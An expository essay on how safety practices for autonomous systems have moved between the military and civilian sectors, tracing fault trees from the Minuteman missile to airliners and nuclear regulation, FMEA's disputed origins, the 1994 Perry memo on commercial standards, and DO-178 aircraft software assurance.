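# How safety practices for autonomous systems move between the military and civilian sectors

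## What can move between the sectors, and how to tell which way it went

Armed forces and civilian industries both use autonomous systems, meaning machines or programs that select and carry out actions without a person directing each one. Guided missiles, airliner autopilots, driverless cars and AI agents are all autonomous to some degree. Each sector has had to work out how to keep such systems from causing unacceptable harm, and each has borrowed safety practices from the other. A safety practice is any method, written standard, risk threshold or means of enforcement used to prevent such harm.

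The safety practices that move between the sectors can be very different in kind. In the early 1960s engineers at Bell Telephone Laboratories, working on the launch control system of the US Air Force's Minuteman missile, drew a fault tree, a diagram that works back from one unwanted event, through AND and OR gates, to the failures that could cause it. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic entered a contract with the US defence department that included the company's own restrictions on how the department could use its models. Anyone who learns to draw fault trees can use the technique without permission, but a usage restriction has force only while the customer accepts it or somebody can enforce it. Asking which way a practice moved is therefore a different question in each case and needs different evidence.

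### Basic terms

Definitions of autonomy vary. In *Mapping the innovation ecosystem driving the advance of autonomy in weapon systems*, a working paper from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Boulanin (2016) defines it as the ability of a technology to execute tasks without human input, through the interaction of its programming with its environment. By this definition, autonomy is a property that very different technologies can have, rather than a technology itself. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety*, Hall (2017), writing as an analyst on the US Joint Staff, puts more weight on the link between machine and operator, and points out that the degree of autonomy can change during a mission as the system loses and regains contact. Safety evidence gathered while an operator is supervising therefore may not hold once the link drops.

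System safety is the engineering discipline that finds and reduces hazards in a whole system, from design to disposal. The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which the present administration calls the Department of War, describes it as planning for, identifying, documenting and mitigating the hazards that contribute to mishaps. Its description covers software as well as hardware, and counts harm to the public as a mishap. Engineers find hazards through hazard analysis, a structured search for the ways a system could cause harm. A fault tree is one form of it.

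Finding hazards does not show that a system is safe enough. Assurance means producing evidence that the system meets its safety requirements. Much of that evidence comes from test and evaluation, verification and validation, which the Pentagon shortens to TEVV. Hall distinguishes verification, which checks whether a system meets its requirements, from validation, which checks whether it operates as intended. A drone could pass verification by detecting every obstacle listed in its specification, but fail validation because the people who wrote the specification forgot to include smoke.

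Risk acceptance is a named official's formal decision to operate the system despite the risk that always remains. In the Pentagon's process as Hall described it in 2017, the organisation that wants a new weapon must first ask whether the risk is unacceptable given the benefit. Reviewers then assess how forces will store, handle, transport and use the weapon, and the programme needs their assessment before it can begin detailed engineering and manufacture.

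### Five things that can move

The word "practice" is too broad for tracing which way something moved between the sectors. It helps to separate the technology from the safety practices around it, and to divide those practices into four types.

| What can move | What it is | What a move looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | The machine, component or program itself | An army buys a sensor that a company developed for cars |
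| Method | A way of finding hazards, reducing them or producing evidence | Engineers in the other sector start to draw fault trees |
| Written standard | A document that fixes how people should do the work | A regulator or buyer adopts the other sector's text |
| Risk threshold | The level of risk above which someone must act | Both sectors draw the line in the same place |
| Enforcement | The means of making people comply | A reviewer, court or supplier in one sector can stop a project in the other |

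A method, the written standard for it and the power to enforce that standard need not move between sectors together. *A Survey of Dual-Use Issues* (White, Bell and colleagues, 1996), which the Institute for Defense Analyses wrote for the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, quotes a government commission that listed soldering among the processes common to defence and commercial manufacture. The commission added that defence buyers frequently tie such processes to military standards, which can make them unique to defence and push the two kinds of production into separate factories. Both sectors used soldering, but the written standard and the buyer's power to insist on it stayed in defence, so looking only at the method would wrongly suggest that the sectors had merged.

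By then, US law defined "dual-use" to cover more than hardware. The statutory definition that White and colleagues reproduce includes products, services, standards, processes and acquisition practices that can meet both military and non-military requirements. It does not mention risk thresholds or enforcement. There is less reason to expect these to suit both sectors, because they depend on who bears the harm and who has authority.

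### Spin-off and spin-on

The usual terms for the direction of movement come from the study of defence technology and industrial policy. Spin-off is movement from defence to civilian use, and spin-on is the reverse. GPS, which began as a military system for fixing positions and targets, is a standard example of spin-off.

The term "spin-on" came into use as more technology moved from the civilian sector to the military. Vogel (1989), in *Japanese High Technology, Politics, and Power*, was already describing "spin-ons" that Japan's military could draw from the country's commercial electronics. His examples include a radar-proof ferrite paint that TDK made for bridges, which could be used on stealth aircraft, and an image sensor for video cameras that could help guide missiles. The paint also shows that a technology can move to another sector without much of the safety practice that surrounded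 it. White and colleagues observe that being visible to radar is an important part of air traffic safety, so a paint that hides an aircraft from radar would be a hazard on an airliner.

*Beyond Spinoff* (Branscomb, Carter and colleagues, 1992) suggests by its title that the older term was no longer adequate. White and colleagues cite the book for the point that Cold War spin-off in the United States mostly happened by accident, then subdivide both spin-off and spin-on. "Purposeful" spin-off is a deliberate search for civilian uses of military work. "Direct" spin-on means buying a commercial product as it stands, whereas "indirect" spin-on means paying to influence a commercial development early enough that the result will suit both military and civilian customers. Indirect spin-on makes the direction of transfer hard to identify, because the military has shaped the thing it later appears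 to borrow. The same could happen with a safety standard if defence officials sit on the industry committee that writes it.

The sectors may also exchange nothing useful. In *How to Succeed Without Really Flying*, Friedman and Samuels (1992) suggest that "spin-away" better describes American manufacturing after the Second World War, when secrecy rules and specialised business practices separated military and civilian production. They argue that in Japan, the same companies did both kinds of work and technology passed easily in both directions.

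People who make claims about direction usually have a stake in the answer. White and colleagues found that the armed services' research establishments favoured spin-off, which made their own work look valuable to the wider economy, while the Pentagon's civilian leaders favoured spin-on, which could bring cheaper equipment sooner. Proof that commercial technology would do a government laboratory's job was close to an argument for closing the laboratory. It seems wise to ask who benefits from claims about which sector taught the other to build safe machines.

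### Four tests of direction

The simplest test is which sector used the practice first. It works best for methods, since there is often a dated early report or drawing. However, Schmid (2017), in *The Diffusion of Military Technology*, notes that information about what defence research produces is often secret, especially at the level of whole systems, so what looks like the first use in the civilian sector may only be the first published use. Two groups of engineers who face similar failures can also develop similar techniques independently, in which case the earlier date is no evidence of borrowing.

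Citation is better evidence on that point. If a civilian regulator's guidance cites a military standard, someone on the civilian side had presumably read it. But people also carry practices with them when they change jobs, which leaves no citation. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Pathways of Technological Diffusion in Japan* records that in 1988 the manufacturer Shin Meiwa put a manager with no aircraft experience in charge of its aircraft business. He had previously worked on consumer durables, including the mass production of refrigerated showcases for supermarkets. The company had just won its first order from Boeing and needed to move from small runs of military aircraft to larger commercial volumes. The system he introduced was new to its military side. Although this was a production system rather than a safety practice, a way of checking for hazards could spread the same way, and a search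 of published standards would miss it.

For written standards and risk thresholds it matters more who made the practice compulsory. Engineers may know of a technique for years and use it only when a buyer or regulator requires it, and the requirement usually has a date and an author. Shared contractors are the weak point here. American prime contractors kept their military and civilian aircraft work strictly apart, according to Friedman and Samuels, but their subcontractors mixed the two more readily. A 1992 survey that 

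Research cited in MIT Sloan Management Review found that more than three quarters of defence subcontractors around Puget Sound, in Washington State, sold less than half of their output to military projects. Such a company can carry a practice from its civilian line to its military line long before civilian or military authorities write a rule, so the order in which the rules appeared is weak evidence of where the practice began.

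The test for enforcement is who can refuse the practice and still do business. Boulanin describes arms production as a market with one customer, the state, in which companies rarely develop a product without a guarantee that they can sell it. A supplier in that position can hardly refuse the customer's safety standard. Large civilian technology companies have more freedom to refuse because, as Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) remark in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, they often have little interest in military contracts. The test does not detect cases where the two sides already agree. If a military customer's own rules already forbid what the supplier forbids, signing the contract does not show that the customer gave way. Outsiders also cannot apply the test when the terms of the contract are secret.

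The four tests can give different answers for the same practice. A method might begin in a missile programme, enter a civilian regulation, and return to defence as a condition of buying civilian parts. The priority test would then point to defence and the compulsion test to the civilian sector. Both answers would be correct, because the tests measure different things.

### What researchers have counted

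For technology, there have been attempts at measurement. Boulanin mapped where research relevant to autonomy in weapons was taking place. For universities, he counted publications on topics such as machine learning and computer vision, an indicator he calls imperfect because it reflects neither quality nor impact and covers only papers in English. For government research agencies, he looked for budgets and project lists in the largest arms-producing countries. For companies, he surveyed the industries doing relevant work, from robotics and cars to surveillance and arms.

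He concluded that the civilian sector led, particularly internet companies and carmakers. By one estimate he cites, five of the biggest US defence contractors together spent about $4 billion a year on research and development, less than half of what Microsoft or Toyota spent alone. Boulanin and Verbruggen reached the same conclusion a year later. Both studies add that defence companies remained crucial, because armed forces could rarely use commercial autonomous technology without modifying it. Civilian engineers can often map or structure the place where a robot will work, but a military robot must cope with unfamiliar ground and an enemy trying to deceive it.

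The finding is good evidence about publicly known work in the mid-2010s. The United States was the only country to publish a figure for military research on autonomy, $149 million for the 2015 fiscal year, and Boulanin could find no substantial information on relevant projects in China, France, Israel, Italy or South Korea. He also could not find out what arms companies' internal research departments were working on. Secret military work would shift the balance back towards defence, but nobody can tell from open sources by how much.

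Schmid used patents and the citations between them to follow inventions from organisations that serve defence, which comes closer to measuring movement than mapping where research happens. After controlling for other influences, he found no statistically significant difference between the rates at which military and civilian technologies spread. Scholars had generally thought that military technology spreads poorly because of classification, export controls, demanding specifications and product cycles that last for decades. Schmid's finding is compatible with SIPRI's result, since a sector can do most of the research without each of its inventions spreading any further. But it counts against the assumption that whatever starts in defence stays there, at least for inventions that people were free to patent.

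None of these studies counts safety practices. SIPRI's 2016 paper comes nearest. It lists verification and validation among eleven research areas that matter for autonomy and notes that the field's research community was small compared with that of computer vision, but it omits the subject from its publication rankings. Boulanin expected carmakers to play a crucial part in developing standards for verification and validation, but that forecast was based on their strong interest in demonstrating that their vehicles were safe, not on measurement. Patents would also be a poor guide, because engineers do not ordinarily patent a hazard analysis or a risk threshold. Evidence of safety practices can be found elsewhere, such as in the revision history of a standard, the clauses of a contract or the text of a regulation, and the four tests are ways to interpret it.

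### The main views

There are five competing views of how safety practices move between the sectors, and they partly address different questions. One is that defence is the source, because missile programmes developed the hazard analysis methods that civil aviation and nuclear power later adopted. Another is that civilian industry plays the larger role, because armed forces have adopted its commercial standards, aviation software rules and safety cases. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. A third view is that each sector reworks the practices it borrows instead of adopting them whole. Its supporters cite the history of MIL-STD-882, the Pentagon's system safety standard, as evidence.

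The other two concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Some argue that frontier AI has reversed the direction of transfer, so that AI companies now supply the military with safety practices, including limits on use, along with the models. Others reply that the companies borrowed defence's terms for risk and safety but set less demanding thresholds for them.

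## The view that defence is the source: hazard analysis from missiles to airliners and reactors

The case for defence as the source starts with the US Air Force's nuclear missiles. Shipbuilders had learned much of their safety practice from accidents, but in the early 1960s the Air Force was about to put hundreds of these missiles under largely automatic control, and it could not wait for an accident to show what might set one off. Its contractors had to look for failures that had never happened, and the techniques they developed later spread to airliners, reactors and other civilian machines. The claim is mainly about methods. It also covers written standards, but hardly concerns the power to enforce them.

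### Minuteman and the origin of system safety

Minuteman was an intercontinental ballistic missile kept ready in underground silos, in squadrons of 50. In July 1961 the Secretary of the Air Force asked a committee under James Fletcher, of the Space General Corporation, to examine its safety. The committee reported in the U.S. Air Force's *Fletcher Committee Report* (1961) that about a thousand wires ran from each launch control centre into a network serving the whole squadron, which it compared to one big digital computer. It knew of no earlier safety rules for a system this automated. The Pentagon's June 1960 directive on nuclear weapon safety consisted mostly of rules of conduct for people, which were of little use where a machine had replaced them. The committee added that machines take longer to change than procedures.

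The committee then looked for ways the system could go wrong. It found that during maintenance one person alone could reach the decoders in a silo, learn the launch codes and, given enough time, fire the entire squadron. The Air Force's design criteria put the probability of an accidental launch so low that the committee thought the figure meant very little, because the chance that nobody had thought of the worst failure was probably much higher. The members also did not accept the usual assumption that events are independent, at least for people working in similar conditions. They pointed out that aircraft hijackings and attacks on police officers come in spurts.

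Even so, the committee asked for more analysis of failures. Western Electric, the manufacturing arm of the Bell telephone system, had already begun a study for the Air Force, and the committee wanted the study to continue with more realistic estimates. The members also complained about timing. The Air Force was developing, testing and deploying Minuteman all at once, and a major change could take two years to reach an operational squadron. The committee thought the designers who conceived the system two or three years earlier could have included every safety feature it now suggested from the start.

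Starting early became a central idea of system safety. Boeing's *Fault Tree for Safety*, a November 1968 guide for managers and designers, gave the discipline's goal as finding and controlling hazards as early in a system's life as possible. It also explained why reliability engineering was not enough, using the example of a leak in an engine's fuel line. A reliability analyst would normally ask only whether the leak was bad enough to put the engine out of tolerance. A safety analyst would also have to consider fire, uneven thrust, the loss of equipment that the engine drives, and whether the aircraft still had the range to get home.

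The Defense Department issued *System safety program for systems and associated subsystems and equipment, requirements for* (1969), better known as MIL-STD-882, on 15 July 1969. The 18-page standard replaced a military specification of June 1966. Its stated purpose, reproduced in GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice for System Safety* (1969), was to set uniform requirements for system safety programmes and to guide the people who wrote plans for them. It was the first of several versions, and by the time of the Department of Defense's *System Safety Program Requirements* (1977), the standard covered every department and agency of the Pentagon.

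### How a fault tree works

The best-known method to come out of Minuteman is the fault tree. Ericson (2000), in *Fault Tree Analysis*, credits it to H. A. Watson of Bell Telephone Laboratories, working with A. Mearns, in about 1961. Boeing gave the year as 1962, and Bell's written study of the launch control system is dated 15 September 1962. Bell's own explanation of the method survives because Boeing reprinted the main parts of that study in its 1963 *WS-133B Fault Tree Analysis Program Plan* for a later version of the missile system.

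Bell's engineers introduced the idea with a domestic hot-water tank. The event to avoid is the tank bursting (F). For that to happen, the relief valve must fail (A) and the burner must stay on. The burner stays on if the temperature sensor fails (B), or the controller fails (C), or the gas valve fails to close (D). An AND gate joins the relief valve to the burner, and an OR gate joins the three ways the burner can stay on. In Boolean algebra, where every statement is either true or false, this becomes:

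F = A × (B + C + D)

The multiplication sign stands for AND and the plus sign for OR. An analyst can break each event down further, stopping at parts whose failure rates are known. The analyst then works back up the tree, multiplying the probabilities at each AND gate if the events are independent, and adding them at each OR gate, which is approximately correct if they are small.

The structure of a fault tree can reveal a weakness before anyone puts numbers on it. The Fletcher committee had recommended a launch enable system, which would keep each missile disabled until a separate order arrived, and the Air Force had since added one. A household boiler should fail off, but the designers made this system fail in the armed position so that an enemy could not put the squadron out of action by damaging it. Bell's engineers found that this branch of the tree consisted mostly of OR gates, which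 meant that any one of many faults would remove the protection.

Bell also worked out how much inspection helps. Suppose an accident requires two parts to be in a failed state together, and they fail at constant rates λ₁ and λ₂ over a period T. If nobody checks either part, the probability is about λ₁λ₂T². If engineers divide the period into n equal intervals and repair one of the parts at the end of each, it becomes about:

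½ × (1 + 1/n) × λ₁λ₂T²

A single check halfway through (n = 2) cuts the risk by a quarter. Nine checks cut it by 45 per cent, and no amount of checking one part can cut it by more than half. The engineers were surprised that the reduction is the same whether the more reliable or the less reliable part is checked.

A fault tree can most easily mislead at its AND gates, where probabilities are multiplied. Suppose a machine has two control channels and becomes dangerous only if both fail. Each fails independently with probability 0.001, so the AND gate gives 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001, or one in a million. Now suppose a shared cause, such as the failure of a common power supply, disables both at once with probability 0.00001. The total is now about 0.000011, or eleven times the original answer, and the shared cause accounts for roughly 91 per cent of it.

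| Version of the system | Channels fail separately | Shared cause | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 0.000001 | 0.00001 | 0.000011 |
| Each channel ten times more reliable | 0.00000001 | 0.00001 | 0.00001001 |
| Shared cause ten times rarer | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.000002 |

Making the shared cause ten times rarer lowers the total by more than 80 per cent, whereas making both channels ten times more reliable lowers it by only 9 per cent.

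Boeing's 1963 plan contains the algebra for this problem. If A is the shared cause and B and C are the separate failures of the two channels, the tree gives (A + B) × (A + C), which simplifies to A + (B × C). Multiplying the two branches without simplifying first gives 0.00101 × 0.00101, or about 0.000001, less than a tenth of the right answer. Boeing proved that a fault shared by the branches under an AND gate always makes the unsimplified result too low. Under an OR gate the result is too high, which is the safer error. The algebra only covers shared causes that someone has drawn on the tree, so it does not address the Fletcher committee's worry about failures nobody has thought of.

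Another gap was that Boeing's definition of a fault excluded human intervention, and under its ground rules, analysts started from a system that was properly connected and operated. Yet the Fletcher committee had considered the behaviour of launch crews the most uncertain part of the system. Bell's engineers warned that people tend to put faith in calculated probabilities, "forgetting their shaky foundations", and said the value of their own figures lay in showing where the critical areas were.

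### From the missile to the airliner

Fault trees spread through the missile industry because the Air Force insisted on them. Its contract for the later Minuteman system required an analysis of the probability of an inadvertent launch, and of an authorised launch that sent an armed warhead to the wrong place. Aerojet General, Autonetics, Avco, Boeing, Hercules, Sylvania and Thiokol each had to draw trees for the equipment they supplied, and an integrating contractor combined these into one. The seven companies' representatives met every month. If the source of a practice is whoever made it compulsory, this is clear evidence for defence.

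Ericson says that David Haasl of Boeing recognised the technique's importance in 1963 and that Boeing began applying it to the entire missile in 1964. The first technical papers followed in June 1965, at a system safety conference in Seattle. Ericson dates Boeing's use of fault trees on commercial aircraft to about 1966. Boeing's guide supports that date, since the 1968 version replaced an edition of January 1966. Boeing wrote in the guide that the technique had succeeded on Minuteman and that its engineers had then adapted it to aircraft, including the Supersonic Transport (an airliner then in development) and other recent commercial designs.

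The adaptation took some work because a missile waits in one state for years, whereas an aircraft taxis, climbs, cruises and lands, and its engines fail more often at full power than at idle. An aircraft also has a crew, so Boeing now wanted analysts to include human error, both deliberate and inadvertent, and used flight simulators to measure how well crews coped with emergencies. The company admitted that getting numbers for human performance had been "a slow and sometimes painful process."

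Boeing illustrated the aircraft version with a hypothetical airliner that loses its steering on take-off. Its analysts drew the tree, entered failure rates and ran a computer simulation of random failures over 100 million flight hours. The simulated aircraft lost steering 0.012 times per 100,000 hours. One of the main causes was loose parts jamming the linkage behind the rudder pedals, so the analysts gave the linkage a protective cover and made several other changes. The rate fell to 0.0043. Boeing estimated that directly simulating a tree with 300 gates and an event probability of one in 100,000 would take about 275 hours of computer time. A sampling method that made failures artificially frequent, then corrected for this in the results, cut this to 17 minutes.

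The failure rates came from both sectors. Boeing drew on Air Force and Navy maintenance records and on operating experience from nearly every airline in what it called the free world. Civilian operators therefore supplied part of the evidence that made the defence method useful on an airliner.

Citations support the same conclusion as the dates. In *Introduction to Fault Tree Analysis*, Recht (1974) presented the technique to members of the Society of Automotive Engineers, which covers both cars and aircraft. His references include Mearns of Bell Laboratories, Haasl, and two other authors at Boeing. In this case at least, Recht was writing for civilian engineers and had plainly learned from people who developed the method for a missile.

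### Reactors and the regulator's handbook

*The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes the early use of fault trees in nuclear engineering. Engineers used them on small reactors for satellites, on the production reactors at Hanford, and in the design of civilian reactors. Hanford made plutonium for nuclear weapons, so part of this early use was defence work. Because data were scarce and engineers knew they might have missed something, they used the trees to compare versions of a design and put little trust in the overall probability.

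The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) estimated the accident risks of commercial nuclear power plants in the United States. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology directed it with Saul Levine of the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor. It took three years and cost $3 million. In its history of the project, the NRC credits the team with improving the fault tree method far beyond earlier efforts. Some officials had hoped to prove that reactors were safe by comparing meltdowns with other disasters. The study's summary presented very low accident probabilities with more confidence than the data justified, and critics attacked the calculations.

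Bell's engineers had warned about this mistake in 1962. Although its totals were uncertain, the study recovered its reputation after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power plant, because it had identified weaknesses that led to the accident. The wider approach, probabilistic risk assessment, estimates how likely accidents are and how much harm they would do, often with fault trees. Wellock (2011), in *The Reactor Safety Study*, argued that its users could concentrate on making reactors safer once they no longer had to prove that reactors were the safest of all technologies.

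The NRC's staff learned the method largely in the classroom. From 1975 Haasl, by then at the Institute of System Sciences, taught a short course with Norman Roberts of the University of Washington and members of the NRC's staff. More than 200 NRC employees and contractors attended. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) explains that the course became a book partly because much of the material on constructing fault trees had never been written down. Haasl, one of the book's four authors, had worked on Minuteman's fault trees at Boeing, which makes him a direct personal link between the missile and the civilian regulator.

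The Air Force's way of enforcing the method did not carry over to nuclear power. Minuteman's contractors had to produce fault trees under contract, whereas the handbook cited a review group's recommendation that the NRC could and should use them more widely, which was advice to a regulator about its own work. The NRC's files also contain a copy of the 1977 version of MIL-STD-882, the Pentagon's standard, but having a copy does not mean the NRC imposed it on power companies.

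### Failure modes and effects analysis

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) works in the opposite direction from a fault tree. The analyst begins with a single part, lists the ways it can fail, and traces what each failure would do to the rest of the system. For the hot-water tank, the analyst would record that a relief valve stuck shut has no immediate effect but leaves the tank unprotected against excess pressure. A version that also ranks failures by seriousness is called failure modes, effects and criticality analysis (FMECA).

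The two methods miss different things. FMEA covers every part, including those whose failure nobody has linked to a particular accident. But it normally follows one failure at a time, so it can miss an accident that requires two failures. A fault tree handles combinations of failures well, but includes only failures that contribute to the event at the top of the tree.

In the usual history, FMEA came out of defence even earlier than the fault tree did. It began with a US military procedure, MIL-P-1629, dated 9 November 1949, then passed to the space programme and later to carmakers. The first step is hard to confirm. In *History of FMEA*, on a forum for quality engineers, Jimmy123 noted that training courses repeat the story and asked who had seen the document. The Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980) lists the standards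 it replaced, which date from 1974 and 1977. Its title is identical to the one the usual history gives the 1949 procedure. The 1949 document may well have existed, but some of what people now say about it could have come from the later standard with the same number.

PPI's *FMECA for C4ISR Facilities*, a manual on military command and communications facilities, credits NASA with developing FMECA to improve the reliability of space hardware. If that is right, the method started in a civilian agency, although many of NASA's contractors also built missiles.

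Spaceflight's use of FMEA is well documented. The oldest written standard with a firm date is SAE International's *Design Analysis Procedure for Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis (FMECA)* (1967), which appeared seven years before the military standard of 1974. SAE, a professional body then called the Society of Automotive Engineers, issued it as a recommended practice for aerospace. SAE had members in both the aerospace and car industries, so it is an obvious way the method could have reached carmakers. Many histories say carmakers adopted it in the 1970s, but a reply on the same forum recalls, without proof, something similar in car factories early in the twentieth century. The claim that defence taught carmakers FMEA is therefore plausible but much weaker than the claim about fault trees.

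### NASA's detour and the return from nuclear power

Danger and complexity were not enough to make NASA keep using quantitative methods. Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002) report in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* that a calculation early in the Apollo programme gave an unacceptably low probability of landing astronauts on the Moon and bringing them back safely. The result discouraged NASA from doing more calculations of that kind, and the agency relied on FMEA and other qualitative methods until after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. NASA had the same sort of hardware as the missile programmes and access to the same methods, so the adoption of a safety practice depends not only on need but also on whether managers are willing to accept the results.

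When NASA returned to fault trees, it learned them from the nuclear industry. Stamatelatos and colleagues describe the NRC's 1981 handbook as the leading technical source on the method, used in every field that applies it, and present NASA's handbook as an updated version for aerospace. William Vesely, who led the writing of NASA's handbook, had worked on the 1981 one while at the NRC. Ericson likewise says that fault trees spread to other countries mainly through nuclear power, and he dates their adoption by the chemical industry to the 1980s and by robotics to the 1990s. By then, engineers were probably learning this missile-programme technique from a civilian regulator's handbook.

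The nuclear handbook did still teach a defence method, the fault tree, but this gave nuclear engineers a better tool for a problem they already had. Wellock shows that they had been trying to calculate accident probabilities for decades before the Reactor Safety Study, and the study was as much the end of that effort as the start of a new one. In Britain in 1967 F. R. Farmer, a nuclear safety expert, proposed a limit on how much radioactivity an accident could release, depending on how probable the accident was. The American engineer Chauncey Starr also took up the question of how much risk the public should accept, a question that owed little to Minuteman.

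It is also unclear how far the inventors can be called "defence". Bell Laboratories was the research arm of a telephone company. Its report traced the algebra behind fault trees to George Boole's 1854 book and mentioned switching algebra, a close relative that telephone engineers used to design circuits. The Air Force provided an urgent problem, the money and a contract that made the work compulsory, while much of the expertise came from civilian communications.

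Boeing is a similar case because it wrote its safety guide for designers of both military and civilian aircraft. A company that has trained its engineers to draw fault trees for the Air Force can use them on an airliner without a formal transfer. This is good evidence that missile work came first, but it also means that the method's move into civil aviation depended on a company with customers in both markets.

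## The view that civilian industry is the source: commercial standards, aviation software and safety cases

A company with customers in both markets can carry safety practices in either direction. People who see civilian industry as the main source point to decisions that defence ministries made from the 1990s on. The Pentagon told its buyers to prefer commercial standards to its own. Military aircraft programmes adopted civil aviation's software guidelines, and Britain's Ministry of Defence began to require safety cases, which operators of nuclear plants and oil platforms were already writing. Most of this evidence concerns written standards, although a method and a risk threshold also passed from civilian to military use.

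### The Perry memo

In the early 1990s the Pentagon had about 30,000 military specifications and standards. The specifications described products, and the standards described how to make, test or manage them. *Acquisition Reform* (1994), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, lists several reasons for them, including making equipment that works in extreme conditions and protecting the government against fraud. But they also separated military from commercial production, as White and colleagues noted of soldering. *Will Commercial Specifications Meet Our Future Air Power Needs?* (McNally, 1998) describes a manufacturer that set up a separate assembly line to meet the military specification for white gloves. The military gloves cost $32 a pair, and the company sold nearly identical ones commercially for $20.

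On 29 June 1994 Defense Secretary William Perry reversed the Pentagon's order of preference for specifications and standards. In a memo, the Department of Defense's *Specifications & Standards* (1994), he told buyers to begin with a performance specification, which states what a product must achieve and leaves the method to the supplier. If that was not practicable, they had to use a non-government standard, meaning one from an industry or professional body. They could use a military standard only "as a last resort, with an appropriate waiver" from the official who decided whether the programme could proceed to its next stage. Naval nuclear propulsion was an exception because by law the programme's director chose its standards.

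In the memo, Perry also told the armed services to reduce direct government oversight and to replace some testing, inspection and military quality assurance with process controls and non-government standards. Process controls monitor how a factory makes something, so inspectors have less need to examine each finished item. GAO reported that two Army commands had already saved $42 million on tests and inspections in ten months, mostly by using process controls.

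Perry's reasons were cost and access to technology, not safety. According to McNally, an Air Force officer who specialised in contracting, the Pentagon's procurement spending had fallen by 70 per cent since 1985. Commercial electronics companies designed a new generation of products in three or four years, whereas the Pentagon took eight to ten, so many military systems were obsolete before they entered service. Perry hoped companies would sell the Pentagon their latest technology if they could keep their usual ways of working.

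In November 1994 the Department of Defense announced that it had adopted more than 1,200 commercial standards since February, raising its total by nearly 20 per cent. It also planned to replace its software development standards with a commercial one, and issued a new military standard, MIL-STD-498, as an interim measure. McNally found similar changes in individual programmes. The number of military specifications and standards for maintenance work on the C-130 transport aircraft fell from 200 to five, and the request for proposals for a new guided bomb, the Joint Direct Attack Munition, contained none.

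These counts are weaker evidence about where the practices came from. Perry had told officials to adopt and list the non-government standards that the Pentagon was already using, so some of the 1,200 may have been in use before they were listed. He also wanted the Pentagon to turn some of its own standards into non-government ones. The Pentagon could therefore adopt an industry standard that engineers had first written for a missile programme, and the count would make it look civilian in origin.

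GAO was also cautious about the reform because the Pentagon had been trying for more than 20 years to reduce its reliance on military standards, with only modest success. Of the 24 recommendations behind the new programme, 17 had appeared in earlier reports. GAO also wanted better data on the benefits. McNally later cited savings of more than $2 billion, but described them as anecdotal and said other reforms had contributed.

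McNally supported the memo but called the services' implementation of it "overzealous". In the Army, the unwritten rule was that programme managers who wanted approval should not list any military standards. Some copied the text of a standard into the contract without its title, or cited it "for guidance only". Officials also cancelled standards before anyone had written replacements. McNally was particularly concerned about documents that defined as much as a third of the parts on most aircraft. The Aerospace Industries Association complained that the Pentagon was cancelling documents that represented the best commercial practice, which suggests that civilian manufacturers had been relying on military standards.

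The Pentagon could also lose access to safety evidence. McNally describes a government organisation that tested commercial power converters and planned to publish the results online, but withheld them after vendors threatened to sue. A buyer that stops setting its own tests needs to see results from someone else's, and commercial suppliers had reasons to keep theirs private. The reform eventually reached MIL-STD-882, the Pentagon's system safety standard, but the clearest case of the military adopting a civilian safety standard is in aircraft software.

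### How DO-178 works

DO-178 is civil aviation's main guideline for software on aircraft. RTCA, an American standards body, issued it in 1982 and revised it in 1985, 1992 and 2012. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) explains the 1992 version, DO-178B. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts DO-178B as one way to get approval for software, though not the only way.

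The process starts with the aircraft functions that software performs, such as the autopilot or fuel management. For each one, engineers ask what would happen if it stopped, worked wrongly or acted when it should not. The last two are often more dangerous than losing the function. Civil aviation's guidelines for this assessment include fault trees, so a military programme that adopts the civil process also adopts a method that began in the military, with the Minuteman missile.

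The worst effect of a failure sets the software's assurance level, and the level sets how many objectives the developers must meet:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Tolerable rate per flight hour | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: the aircraft cannot continue to fly and land safely | About 1 in a billion | 66 |
| B | Hazardous: safety margins fall sharply, or the crew can no longer cope reliably | About 1 in 10 million | 65 |
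| C | Major: a smaller loss of safety margin, or noticeably more work for the crew | About 1 in 100,000 | 57 |
| D | Minor: a slight loss of safety margin | No figure | 28 |
| E | No effect on safety | No figure | 0 |

The objectives cover plans, reviews, tests and records, including a trace from each requirement to its code and tests. People independent of the development team must do some of the checks.

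Rushby shows where the one-in-a-billion figure could have come from. A fleet of 100 aircraft of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, flies about 10 million hours in total. If each aircraft has ten systems, each with ten ways to cause a catastrophe, there are 100 possible catastrophes. For none of them to be expected in the life of the fleet, each must have a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour. Modern fleets are much larger and fly more, but regulators have kept the figure.

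No developer could demonstrate that rate by testing, since running one copy of a program for a billion hours would take about 114,000 years. The objectives instead check whether the software is correct, and Rushby points out that it is not obvious why more checks of correctness should mean a lower rate of failure. He favours an answer that other researchers had proposed, which is to estimate the probability that the software is perfect, meaning that it will never cause a safety failure however long it runs. Perfect software cannot fail dangerously, so:

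P(failure) = P(software is imperfect) × P(failure, if it is imperfect)

Suppose there is one chance in 1,000 that a program is imperfect, and an imperfect program would fail on one use in 1,000. The probability of failure on any one use is then one in a million. More objectives should reduce the chance that the program is imperfect, but that chance is a matter of judgement and nobody can measure it directly.

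Another difficulty is that DO-178B does not explain what most of its objectives are for. At Level A, tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If software allows reverse thrust only when the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has pulled a lever, the developers need one test with both conditions true and two more, each with a different condition false. This makes testing thorough, but Rushby identifies two other benefits. Engineers must derive the tests from the requirements, so the requirements have to be very detailed, and any code the tests never reach is exposed as code the requirements don't explain. Anyone who replaced this objective with another thorough kind of testing, including a military programme adapting the standard, could lose both benefits without noticing.

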